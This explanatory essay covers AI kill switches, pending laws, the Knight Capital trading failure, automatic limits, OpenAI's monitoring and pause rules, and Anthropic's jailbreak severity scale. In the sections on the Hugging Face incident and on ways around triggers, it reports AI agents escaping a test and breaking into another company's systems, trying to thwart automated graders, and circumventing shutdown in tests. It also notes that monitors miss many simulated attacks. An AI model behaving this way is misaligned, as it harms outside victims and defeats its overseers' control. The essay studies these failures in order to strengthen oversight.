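An incident of any of the four kinds is covered only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense for most tests, because developers try to provoke dangerous behaviour in the laboratory so that they can correct it, and they would do this less if each success could lead to a shutdown order.

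However, the exclusion might have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation that prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into another company's systems.

The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's production systems were not part of one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI could reply that the break-in occurred during a structured evaluation, although the evaluation had gone badly wrong.

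It could also dispute whether the agents had an unintended goal. Thierer described the system as one "that was directed to do something, and then did it". In his view, the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had given them, but used a method it hadn't authorised. I would be surprised if a court let a company escape the law entirely on that ground, since the bill's examples include a system that disobeys its developer in a high-stakes setting. But the argument could take up valuable time.

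Broadband Breakfast adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas one of the models involved was unreleased. This objection seems weaker, because the requirement to offer the technology to others is part of the definition of a covered company, and OpenAI would meet it through its other products. The definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of computing. However, the definitions repeatedly refer back to "such technology", so a lawyer could still argue that the bill doesn't cover an unreleased model.

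Lieu and Moran could remove most of the doubt by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion when a system affects computers or people outside the test. Without that sentence, their bill may not clearly apply to the incident that made it famous.

### Other proposals, and powers that already exist

Klaassen and Frazier ask who triggers a shutdown. The main alternatives to the AI Kill Switch Act differ considerably on this question, and most of them are not law.

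| Measure | Who could order a stop | Latest position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | The secretary of homeland security | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Apparently the developer | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate; a House bill followed |
| Governor Newsom's order (California) | Not decided | A panel was to study the options |
| Amendment to a cyber security bill (UK) | The secretary of state | Rejected by the government |
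| AI Act (EU) | National authorities, and the Commission for general-purpose models | Law, but some duties start in 2027 and 2028 |

The AI Emergency Button Act seems to leave the decision with developers. *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026), a post on a financial news blog, reports that Senator John Kennedy tried to quickly pass a bill requiring companies to build a kill switch, and that Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it. This was probably the Emergency Button Act. ITPro says the Senate blocked that act's fast passage on 16 September. Eight days later, Tom Kean Jr, another Republican, introduced a bill of the same name in the House.

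A duty to build a switch would help if a company wanted to stop its model and couldn't, but it wouldn't help the victims of the break-ins, because that developer could stop its model and didn't want to. However, the duty gives a hostile administration no power to misuse. Someone who thinks political abuse is the bigger danger could reasonably prefer this bill to Lieu's.

On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order setting up an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide. The panel must consider a kill switch for advanced systems and how one might work. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that Newsom had vetoed a bill requiring such switches nearly two years earlier. He now blamed the federal government's "abject failure" to oversee AI. The panel's role is advisory, so the order leaves open whether a state official should ever be able to use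 the switch.

British MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let ministers make regulations for a last-resort shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds* explains that a service running in several countries may move its traffic abroad when a British data centre closes, while unrelated customers in the same building lose access to their servers. The power might therefore work on a system that runs in only one place, but do mostly harm in other cases.

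The government hadn't endorsed the amendment in the spring. *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by September it had rejected calls for a kill switch. The quotation in the headline continues "created in the US", which is a fair objection to a purely British switch. Britain does have an older power under the Export Control Act 2002, which Mondaq says could cover AI as a technology with military and civilian uses. But that power is mainly meant to prevent transfers abroad, and it would not work well against a system used at home.

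The European Union went furthest in writing shutdown powers into an AI law. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline the authority sets, within 15 working days at most. If the company does nothing, the authority can itself restrict the system or remove it from the national market, and must then tell the Commission and the other member states, which can object. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

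This procedure is closer to ordinary product-safety enforcement than to an emergency stop. Officials evaluate the system and give the company time to respond, which protects it from an order like the one Anthropic received on a Friday evening. But a refund agent that loses £160 a minute would lose about £4.8 million in three weeks, and a system that attacked hospitals could do far more harm. National authorities also have little to enforce against the bank's lending model yet, because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

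In the United States, Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends in January, when every unfinished bill lapses. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, four months after its introduction. His position is about to improve because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, and their party won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

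*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes interest in kill switches from both parties but doubt about what can become law while a Republican is president. Democrats alone wouldn't have the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto, so Lieu will still need support from Republicans such as Moran.

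## The case for automatic stops

Engineers, executives, customers and officials all need time to decide, and some software does most of its damage before any of them notices a problem. An automatic stop uses a rule written in advance, such as a maximum amount of money per hour. If the system breaks the rule, a separate program halts it.

Suppose the retailer normally pays £50 a minute in refunds on a Saturday night, and the fault adds £160 a minute in wrong ones. The retailer has set its payment system to block refunds once they pass £1,000 in any five minutes. Ordinary refunds use up £250 of that, so the system blocks refunds when the wrong ones reach £750, a little under five minutes after the fault begins. The retailer lost £7,200 in the 45 minutes the engineer spent looking for somebody to approve a stop. If genuine refunds never exceed £500 in the retailer's busiest five minutes, the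 system will seldom block refunds when there is no fault.

The retailer can also choose the limit on a quiet day in October, when the head of customer operations can think more calmly about how much money the retailer is prepared to lose. On the last Saturday before Christmas, he knows that every refund he holds up will annoy somebody, and he may well let the agent run for another ten minutes in the hope that the problem clears.

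After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. By the end of Sunday, they had high-level access to several clusters of machines and had collected passwords and keys from servers in four regions.

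The delay came mostly from not knowing about the incident, because OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alert that uncovered it until 19 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, which would have given a person ample time to press a switch. The incident therefore supports automatic detection more strongly than automatic stopping. A failure on the American stock market makes a better case for automatic stopping.

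### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described Knight's failure in detail in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

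Knight used a program called SMARS to split each large order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once the large order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

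On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers that needed the update, and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, events went as follows (Eastern time):

- **8:01 a.m.** An internal system began to send automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff had received 97 of them by 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
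- **9:30 a.m.** The market opened. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders without stopping. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account, the 33 Account.
- **The next 45 minutes or so.** Technology staff looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run Power Peg as well.

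By the time Knight stopped sending orders, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion short. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million per minute of trading. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

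Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account. If the positions built up evenly and all went through that account, they passed the limit within the first second. Orders continued because Knight hadn't linked the limit to any control that could block them. Its monitoring program showed positions but not limits, so anyone watching had to remember the limit. The program also sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight did know how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they reached a profit-and-loss limit.

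People could have stopped the trading sooner. The SEC faulted Knight for not giving its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and with that guidance they might have saved most of the money. But even if they had understood the problem and acted in five minutes, Knight would have lost about $50 million at the average rate of loss.

An automatic block on all outgoing orders would also have worked without a correct diagnosis. Rolling back is usually a sensible first move for an engineer who doesn't know the cause, but at Knight the old version was the dangerous one, so rolling back spread the fault.

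### What trading rules require

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The controls also had to catch orders that looked like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicated others. Knight paid $12 million, a small amount compared with its trading loss, to settle the charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

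The rule also requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, according to the Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). A customer therefore can't loosen a limit. The National Law Review reports that the SEC's staff let a broker pass certain regulatory controls to a client only if the client is also a broker, is better placed to run them, and isn't trading for its own account. A broker may use another company's software but must investigate it properly and keep exclusive control of it.

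The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate which said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice the mistake. The signature gives some protection, but less than it appears to if the person signing doesn't know whether the limits can stop anything.

The European Union has separate requirements for a switch that a person operates and for a limit that works by itself. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its orders that haven't yet gone through. The firm needs a written policy on using this function, and its compliance staff must have either direct access to it or constant contact with somebody who does.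 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm doesn't have to build one button for all its systems, but "a single decision" must be enough to withdraw the orders.

The automatic limit is a throttle on repeated trades. After a set number of repetitions, the trading system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A well-placed throttle would probably have stopped Power Peg within seconds.

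Exchanges must also have protections in case a firm's own limits fail. A companion regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which Britain's FCA reproduces, requires them to cap the number of orders each member can send per second and to have ways of managing sharp price movements. In April 2025 ESMA sent the Commission draft rules that would go further. Exchanges would have to set up circuit breakers, which halt or restrict trading, according to CMS's *ESMA's Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*. They should base changes to the circuit breakers' settings on statistical evidence where possible, according to The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025).

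Regulators have only begun to adapt this system to AI. In February, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national supervisors that touches on AI in algorithmic trading. The briefing isn't binding, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*.

Automatic limits suit trading unusually well because a program can compare the size and price of a position in shares with a set limit. To stop bad medical advice automatically, a developer needs another program to judge what the model wrote, because the advice has no such numbers to check.

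### Automatic stops on AI systems

Spending limits need the least judgement. The retailer's cap on refunds works without any information about why the agent sent them. Limits on actions are similar. For example, the retailer could let the agent change no more than 20 customer records an hour, or require a person's approval for any refund above £200.

OpenAI also uses a second model to check its coding agent, Codex. In "auto-review" mode, the second model examines any action that needs special permission before Codex carries it out, and can block the action or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested from the incident.

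OpenAI has a monitor for businesses that build their own agents on its models, and it can stop a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor reviews a model's reasoning and actions for signs that an agent has misunderstood its instructions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as when deleting data or sending sensitive files. The monitor runs while the agent works, so the agent may finish a harmful action before the monitor identifies it.

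Whether a conversation can be stopped at all depends on how the business connected its software to OpenAI's:

- If it uses the Responses API and one of three methods of preserving a conversation's context, the monitor can block the conversation from continuing.
- If it uses the Responses API without any of those methods, it can receive alerts, but the conversation carries on.
- If it uses the Chat Completions API, this monitor doesn't cover it, although other safety checks do.

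The programmer who chose the connection for the retailer's agent may have thought only about cost and convenience, without realising that the choice also determined whether OpenAI could stop the agent.

On 2 September 2026, OpenAI told two Democrats in the House of Representatives, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that it was building automated shutdown for its own research (The Next Web, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). Its "end goal" is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For now, staff still decide whether to shut a system down after an alert.

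OpenAI's technical report describes a more modest step already in progress, a way to terminate evaluations if alerted staff don't respond within a short period. Toyota's production line works on the same principle. OpenAI's approach seems to me a better first step than full autonomy, because it lets staff make the decision when they are awake without delaying it when they are asleep. However, it would cover only OpenAI's tests, not the products its customers use.

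Some products with "kill switch" in their name need a person to operate them. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. This product is closer to the kill functionality in EU trading rules than to the throttle.

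### Who sets the threshold

Somebody has to set the trigger for an automatic stop in advance, often someone other than the people who would otherwise decide when to stop the system. Others may be able to override the trigger or restart the system afterwards.

| | Trading firm under EU rules | Business using OpenAI's monitored API |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the trigger | The firm, including for clients who trade through its systems | OpenAI |
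| Who may override it | A designated person, for one trade at a time, after the risk department has checked it | OpenAI's instructions describe no override |
| Who may restart | A designated member of staff | There is no general way to resume a stopped conversation |

Small choices about the trigger can have large effects. Suppose a programmer at the retailer sets a limit of £8,000 in any hour instead of £1,000 in any five minutes. The hourly limit can let through more wrong refunds before the block, even though £1,000 every five minutes adds up to £12,000 an hour. Ordinary refunds come to £3,000 an hour, which leaves room for £5,000 of wrong ones, compared with £750 under the five-minute limit. Whoever writes the code probably shouldn't be the one to make a decision worth £4,250 in each incident. The finance department knows better how much the retailer can afford to lose, and the call centre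 knows how many customers will complain if the limit is too tight.

Someone will also want to raise the limit, most likely when the retailer is under pressure to keep paying. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, tells firms to document the reasons for any adjustment and make sure that temporarily adjusted limits return to their earlier values. The retailer could raise its cap for the rush of returns after Christmas and program it to fall back on 15 January, so that nobody has to remember to lower it.

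FINRA's *Market access* reports that some brokers let a trading platform set their capital thresholds, and several weren't sure what the thresholds were. A business that relies entirely on OpenAI's monitor is in much the same position, because it didn't choose the trigger and can't adjust it. It can still add its own limits in software it controls, and OpenAI advises businesses to keep their own safeguards.

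Goryachev, who writes about AI governance on his own website, points out that OpenAI's plan for autonomous shutdown is also a governance decision, since a private company would set the conditions. The objection is fair, but it applies only to leaving the trigger to OpenAI alone. EU trading rules offer a partial answer. They require an algorithm to be monitored in real time by both the trader in charge of it and someone who doesn't report to the trader and can challenge him. An AI developer could require a second person, from outside the team that built the model, to approve any change to the trigger.

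### False stops, missed harms and ways around the trigger

Automatic rules can't account for facts that weren't built into them or supplied to them. Suppose the retailer recalls a heater that might catch fire, and a thousand customers request refunds on the same evening. The refunds are correct, but the cap blocks them. A person who had read the recall notice would let them through.

The payment queue that would reduce the harm from an engineer's needless stop also helps with an automatic one, because she can release the held refunds once she has checked them. A person then decides whether to release the refunds, but only after payments have stopped.

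An automatic stop may also have unforeseen side effects. OpenAI once had trouble serving several models for about half an hour because of an interaction between the automated systems that allocate computing power to them. A protective circuit breaker had earlier paused some of the scheduling. EU trading rules address a similar problem by requiring firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder and to have another way to manage the positions it leaves behind. If Knight had halted SMARS after one minute, someone would still have had to sell the unwanted shares.

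Missed harms are harder to deal with. Knight did have an automatic control on SMARS that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market's best price, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 did. The retailer's cap could also fail completely. If the agent sends each customer's refund to a stranger without increasing the number of refunds, the total stays normal and the cap never blocks anything.

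An automatic stop can also check whether a system's actions match the records behind them. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. The retailer could similarly check that each refund goes to the card that paid for the item. This check is easy to program and would have caught the kettle refund on the first attempt.

Someone has to think of an automatic check before it can be built, and companies tend to guard against problems they have already had. In October 2011, Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote live prices. It fixed that problem but didn't ask whether it could block erroneous orders whatever system sent them.

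Monitors that read a model's reasoning might catch harms that nobody listed in advance, but so far they miss a lot. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught only 8 every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how often the monitoring would miss ordinary faults. But they suggest it is risky for a company to cut its on-call rota because it has bought an automatic monitor, since nobody else would be looking for the faults the monitor misses.

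People and AI systems can also learn to avoid a trigger. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to thwart its automated graders, but found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* reports that some of OpenAI's models circumvented shutdown mechanisms in tests. Both findings are reasons to put the trigger where the agent can't reach it. The retailer's cap should run in the payment system, under a login the agent doesn't have, so that the agent can't change the limit even if it discovers the limit.

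A dishonest employee or an outside thief might know the limit too. With only the five-minute cap, a thief who had taken over the agent could divert £140 a minute on an ordinary night without triggering a stop. If the retailer added the hourly cap of £8,000, the payments would stop after about 36 minutes. A thief who knew about both caps could still take about £80 a minute until someone checked where the money was going.

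## How much evidence should be needed before stopping

The retailer's cap on refunds sets in advance how much evidence is enough to stop the system. With most alerts, the recipient has to decide. An on-call engineer, for example, must judge whether a warning that may be false is strong enough to act on.

Much of the disagreement over evidence is about who has to prove what. A sales manager might argue that a system that has passed its tests should stay on until somebody shows it is doing harm, because customers depend on it and most alerts are false. A safety engineer might reply that anyone who wants to keep a suspect system running should first show it is safe, because other people will suffer if it isn't.

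### The burden of proof

Before release, the burden of proof usually falls on the people who want to go ahead. A developer's safety case has to show that the system is "acceptably safe" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). If the argument fails, the model is not released.

After a system is released, the burden of proof tends to shift to the people who want to stop it, often without anyone having decided that it should. Leaving the system on takes no effort, whereas stopping it requires an order and an explanation.

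The earlier approval may not deserve that much weight. A safety case depends on assumptions, and an alert can show that one of them is false. OpenAI's safety case for a training run in September 2026 assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The model did reach it, which led to OpenAI's 11-day halt. When an alert contradicts such an assumption, it seems fair to return the burden of proof to the people who want to continue, since their earlier argument no longer describes the system they are running.

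People deciding whether to stop an AI system can't expect strict proof in the first hour. Proof of harm usually comes after the harm, and nobody can prove in half an hour that a large model is safe. The law doesn't settle how much evidence short of proof is enough. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system once it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk, while the American AI Kill Switch Act would require a defined incident to have occurred. A bank could read "reason to consider" as one chance in two or one in a hundred. A more useful standard would depend on how much harm could come from stopping a safe system and how much from leaving a dangerous one running.

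### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose a payments company uses an AI system to approve transfers, and an alert suggests that thieves have found a way to get fraudulent ones approved. Stopping the system costs the company $50,000 an hour in lost fees and extra staff. If the alert is correct, the thieves take $2 million an hour until somebody stops them. These figures are invented.

If the company leaves the system on for an hour, it loses *p* × *L* on average, where *p* is the probability that the alert is true and *L* is the hourly harm from a real fault. Stopping the system costs *C* per hour whether or not the alert is true. The company should therefore stop it when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C* / *L*. Here that threshold is $50,000 divided by $2 million, or 2.5%.

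If the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the alert is true, waiting 30 minutes for better evidence costs $100,000 in expected harm. A 30-minute pause costs $25,000, so she should pause first and look for the evidence afterwards.

The retailer's refund agent happens to have the same threshold. A needless stop costs the retailer about £4 a minute in goodwill, and the fault costs £160 a minute.

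One chance in forty is much weaker evidence than most people would want before interrupting a business, and stopping at those odds means that most justified stops will look like mistakes afterwards. If the payments company pauses for 30 minutes after each of ten alerts and only one alert is true, the pauses cost $250,000 and prevent $1 million of fraud. The company is $750,000 better off, even though nine of the pauses were needless. A manager who judged the engineer by how often she was right would push her to wait longer than is good for the company.

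Stopping may also have a fixed cost, which is a reason to check quickly before acting. Suppose restarting the system costs $30,000, however short the pause. If the alert is true, the company will have to stop and restart the system eventually, so the money is wasted only if the alert is false. At a 10% chance that the alert is true, the expected waste is $27,000. Leaving the system on costs $150,000 an hour more than pausing it, or $2,500 a minute, so the cost of waiting reaches $27,000 in about eleven minutes. An engineer should therefore leave the system running if she expects to find out within five minutes whether the alert is true, but pause it if she expects to need half an hour.

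### Frequent false alarms and partial steps

Now suppose that only one in fifty of the company's alerts is true. Stopping the system for an hour after each of fifty alerts would cost $2.5 million and prevent $2 million of fraud, so the company would lose less money by ignoring them all.

A partial step can do better than either. The company could hold only transfers to accounts the customer has never paid. Suppose this costs $5,000 an hour and prevents 60% of the fraud. Over fifty alerts, the company would spend $250,000 and prevent $1.2 million in fraud. The table gives the expected cost of each choice for one hour, including any fraud it lets through.

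| Chance that the alert is true | Leave the system on | Hold transfers to new accounts | Stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $4,000 | $6,600 | $50,000 |
| 2% | $40,000 | $21,000 | $50,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $85,000 | $50,000 |

The hold becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 0.4%, compared with 2.5% for a full stop. With the hold available, a full stop has to be better than the hold, not just better than doing nothing. Going from the hold to a full stop costs another $45,000 an hour and prevents the remaining $800,000 of fraud, so it is worthwhile only above about 5.6%. An engineer who has a cheap partial step should therefore act on weaker evidence than she would without one, but require stronger evidence before shutting everything down.

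Developers already require very little evidence for very small stops, such as blocking one request. Anthropic set the filters on Claude Fable 5 to block requests that don't look clearly safe, even though it knew some of them were probably harmless. A wrongly blocked request does the user little harm, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. If Anthropic applied the same standard to the whole product, it could never sell it. OpenAI can make a similarly small stop by using a monitor to pause a single session.

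A partial step can fail because it relies on an assumption about the fault. If the thieves send money to accounts that their victims have paid before, holding transfers to new accounts prevents nothing. The engineer should treat her 60% as a guess and move to a full stop if the losses continue.

The partial step also has to exist before the alert arrives. Anthropic's filter against the Amazon technique was the obvious narrow remedy for Fable 5, but the company announced it eighteen days after the government's order, so it was not an option on the first evening.

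### Irreversible harm, unknown odds and other people's losses

The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily, so that an hour's delay adds an hour's harm, but some losses happen all at once. Suppose the alert concerns an agent that may be copying the company's customer records. The copying takes 20 minutes and would cost the company $5 million, and stopping the agent afterward would not recover the records. A 30-minute wait would therefore allow the whole theft. A 30-minute pause costs $25,000, so it is justified if the chance of theft is above 0.5%. At a 2% chance, the expected loss is $100,000, so the alert that was too weak to justify a full stop for ordinary fraud is strong enough here.

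Averages are also a poor guide to losses that can't be recovered. A company can earn back $2 million lost to fraud over the following months, but it may not survive losing $200 million. A hospital can't offset a patient's death against the money it saved by ignoring false alarms. When such a loss is possible, it is reasonable to stop the system on weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, though a hospital must also consider patients whom the stop might harm.

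The engineer may not know *p*. She can estimate it for an old monitor by counting how many past alerts were true, but a new monitor has little history, and a short run of false alarms is weak evidence. If one alert in ten were true, twenty in a row would still be false about 12% of the time. So after twenty false alarms and no true ones, she can't be confident that the next alert's chance of being true is below the 2.5% threshold.

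She can still use the rule without estimating the probability exactly. She can start from the threshold and ask herself whether she would bet at 39 to 1 that the alert is false. If she wouldn't, she should pause the system. She is still guessing, but most people find it easier to tell whether they are nearly certain than to choose between 4% and 9%.

Finally, the company may count only its own losses. Suppose that of the $2 million an hour, $200,000 falls on the company and the rest on customers who never get their money back. Counting only its own share, the company should stop only when the probability exceeds 25%. At 10%, it would leave the system on to save itself money, even though the expected harm to everybody was $200,000 an hour. The company may also leave out the losses a stop causes to customers who need their transfers to go through. It would be sensible for somebody outside the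 product team to agree the estimated losses from leaving the system on and from stopping it before there is an incident.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule for its research that puts the burden on the people who want to continue. According to OpenAI, the process works like this:

1. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems.
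2. Those systems examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat the safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system picks up the activity.
4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert that pages the safety, security and research teams.
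5. If the teams can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI's process has two separate 30-minute periods, the first a target for its monitoring system and the second a limit for its staff. If both run their full length, the activity continues for an hour after the monitors detect it, which is already some time after the model began to misbehave. By October, pages usually arrived within 15 minutes of the initial alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

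"Conclusively" is a strict standard. At the payments company, an engineer who thought there was a 1% chance that the alert was true would leave the system on, or hold only the transfers to new accounts. At OpenAI, she would have to pause at the same 1%, because she hasn't ruled the alert out. The stricter standard makes sense for a model that may be able to break into other companies' computers, because the possible harm is very large. Pausing research also doesn't interrupt service to customers. With a large *L* and a small *C*, the threshold could easily be well below 1%.

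OpenAI hasn't published what a pause costs, so outsiders can't check claims about the cost. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) gives experts' estimate of $4 million to $15 million, but that is for the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

There is also some doubt about how binding the rule is. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes staff as "required to pause", while OpenAI wrote that the teams are "expected to". The difference could matter when a researcher wants to finish a week-long experiment and a security engineer has an alert she can't explain.

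It is harder to explain why the activity should continue during the second 30 minutes. If one in ten top-priority alerts is true, pausing at once is the better choice on the payments company's figures. A delay is justified if restarting a workload is expensive and staff can clear most alerts in a few minutes. OpenAI seems to be moving towards earlier stops, since NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can now pause a workload automatically while staff investigate.

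When no automatic stop works, staff must carry out the rule themselves. The automatic stop failed during the September incident, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported. Staff ended the run two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, they were two hours late.

### What better evidence costs

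OpenAI requires this monitoring for two groups of work:

- All evaluations that involve tools, and all reinforcement learning that does (training by trial and error), for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its GPT-5.6 models.
- Every use of Astra with tools in its research, which OpenAI added in August because of the model's possible hacking abilities.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If a set of tests takes 1,000 hours of chip time, checking it takes about another 200, although OpenAI notes that the figure varies a lot between workloads. The percentage applies only to the monitored models, not to all the computing the company uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, and that a spokesperson said customers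 wouldn't pay for the monitoring.

OpenAI makes its alerts more reliable by checking activity in stages. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers, from cheap detectors to automated investigations. OpenAI tuned the first layer to miss as little as possible, even though this produces false alarms, and it also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity for further checks.

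A hypothetical example shows why the stages help. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 agent sessions breach a security boundary. The first layer flags all 10, along with 2,000 harmless sessions, so only about 0.5% of its flags are correct. The second layer checks the flagged sessions more closely and passes on 9 breaches and 100 harmless sessions, which raises the share to about 8%. The third passes on 8 breaches and 8 harmless sessions. Staff now receive 16 alerts instead of 2,010, and half of them are real, so pausing after every alert would be reasonable. But staff never see two of the ten breaches, and the other eight continue while the extra checks run.

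False alarms are still a problem in practice. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reported that by late October OpenAI paged staff around the clock only for the training of its most advanced models. For most other workloads it paged them only during working hours, and it had turned paging off for its employees' own use of Codex. OpenAI also hadn't finished its safeguard for stopping work when staff don't respond. Without that safeguard, a strict time limit offers little protection outside working hours if staff aren't paged until they return.

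### Anthropic's severity scale

With a jailbreak, there may be no doubt that the fault is real, because somebody has demonstrated it. People disagree about how bad it is, as Anthropic and the government did over Fable 5. When Anthropic brought the model back, it pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

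- **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models?
- **Breadth.** For how many different kinds of attack does the same technique work?
- **Ease of weaponization.** How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

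In a more detailed draft, Anthropic adds up the scores on the four criteria to give a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if the developer can't repair the fault soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another. They may not lower it, which helps protect against an executive who wants a milder score for a popular product.

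Capability gain matters more than the other three factors because if it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

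That is reasonable when comparing a model with an old scanner, but less so when comparing it with a competitor's model. If two developers sell models with the same weakness, each can score its own jailbreak at zero because the other's model is also vulnerable, and both models stay on sale. A careless company could lower everyone else's scores by releasing a model with no safeguards. The Fable 5 jailbreak would presumably also score at or near zero, since Anthropic says weaker models could do the same. This may well be the right result, but Anthropic proposed the scale less than three weeks after the government's order and had an interest in criteria that made the order look excessive.

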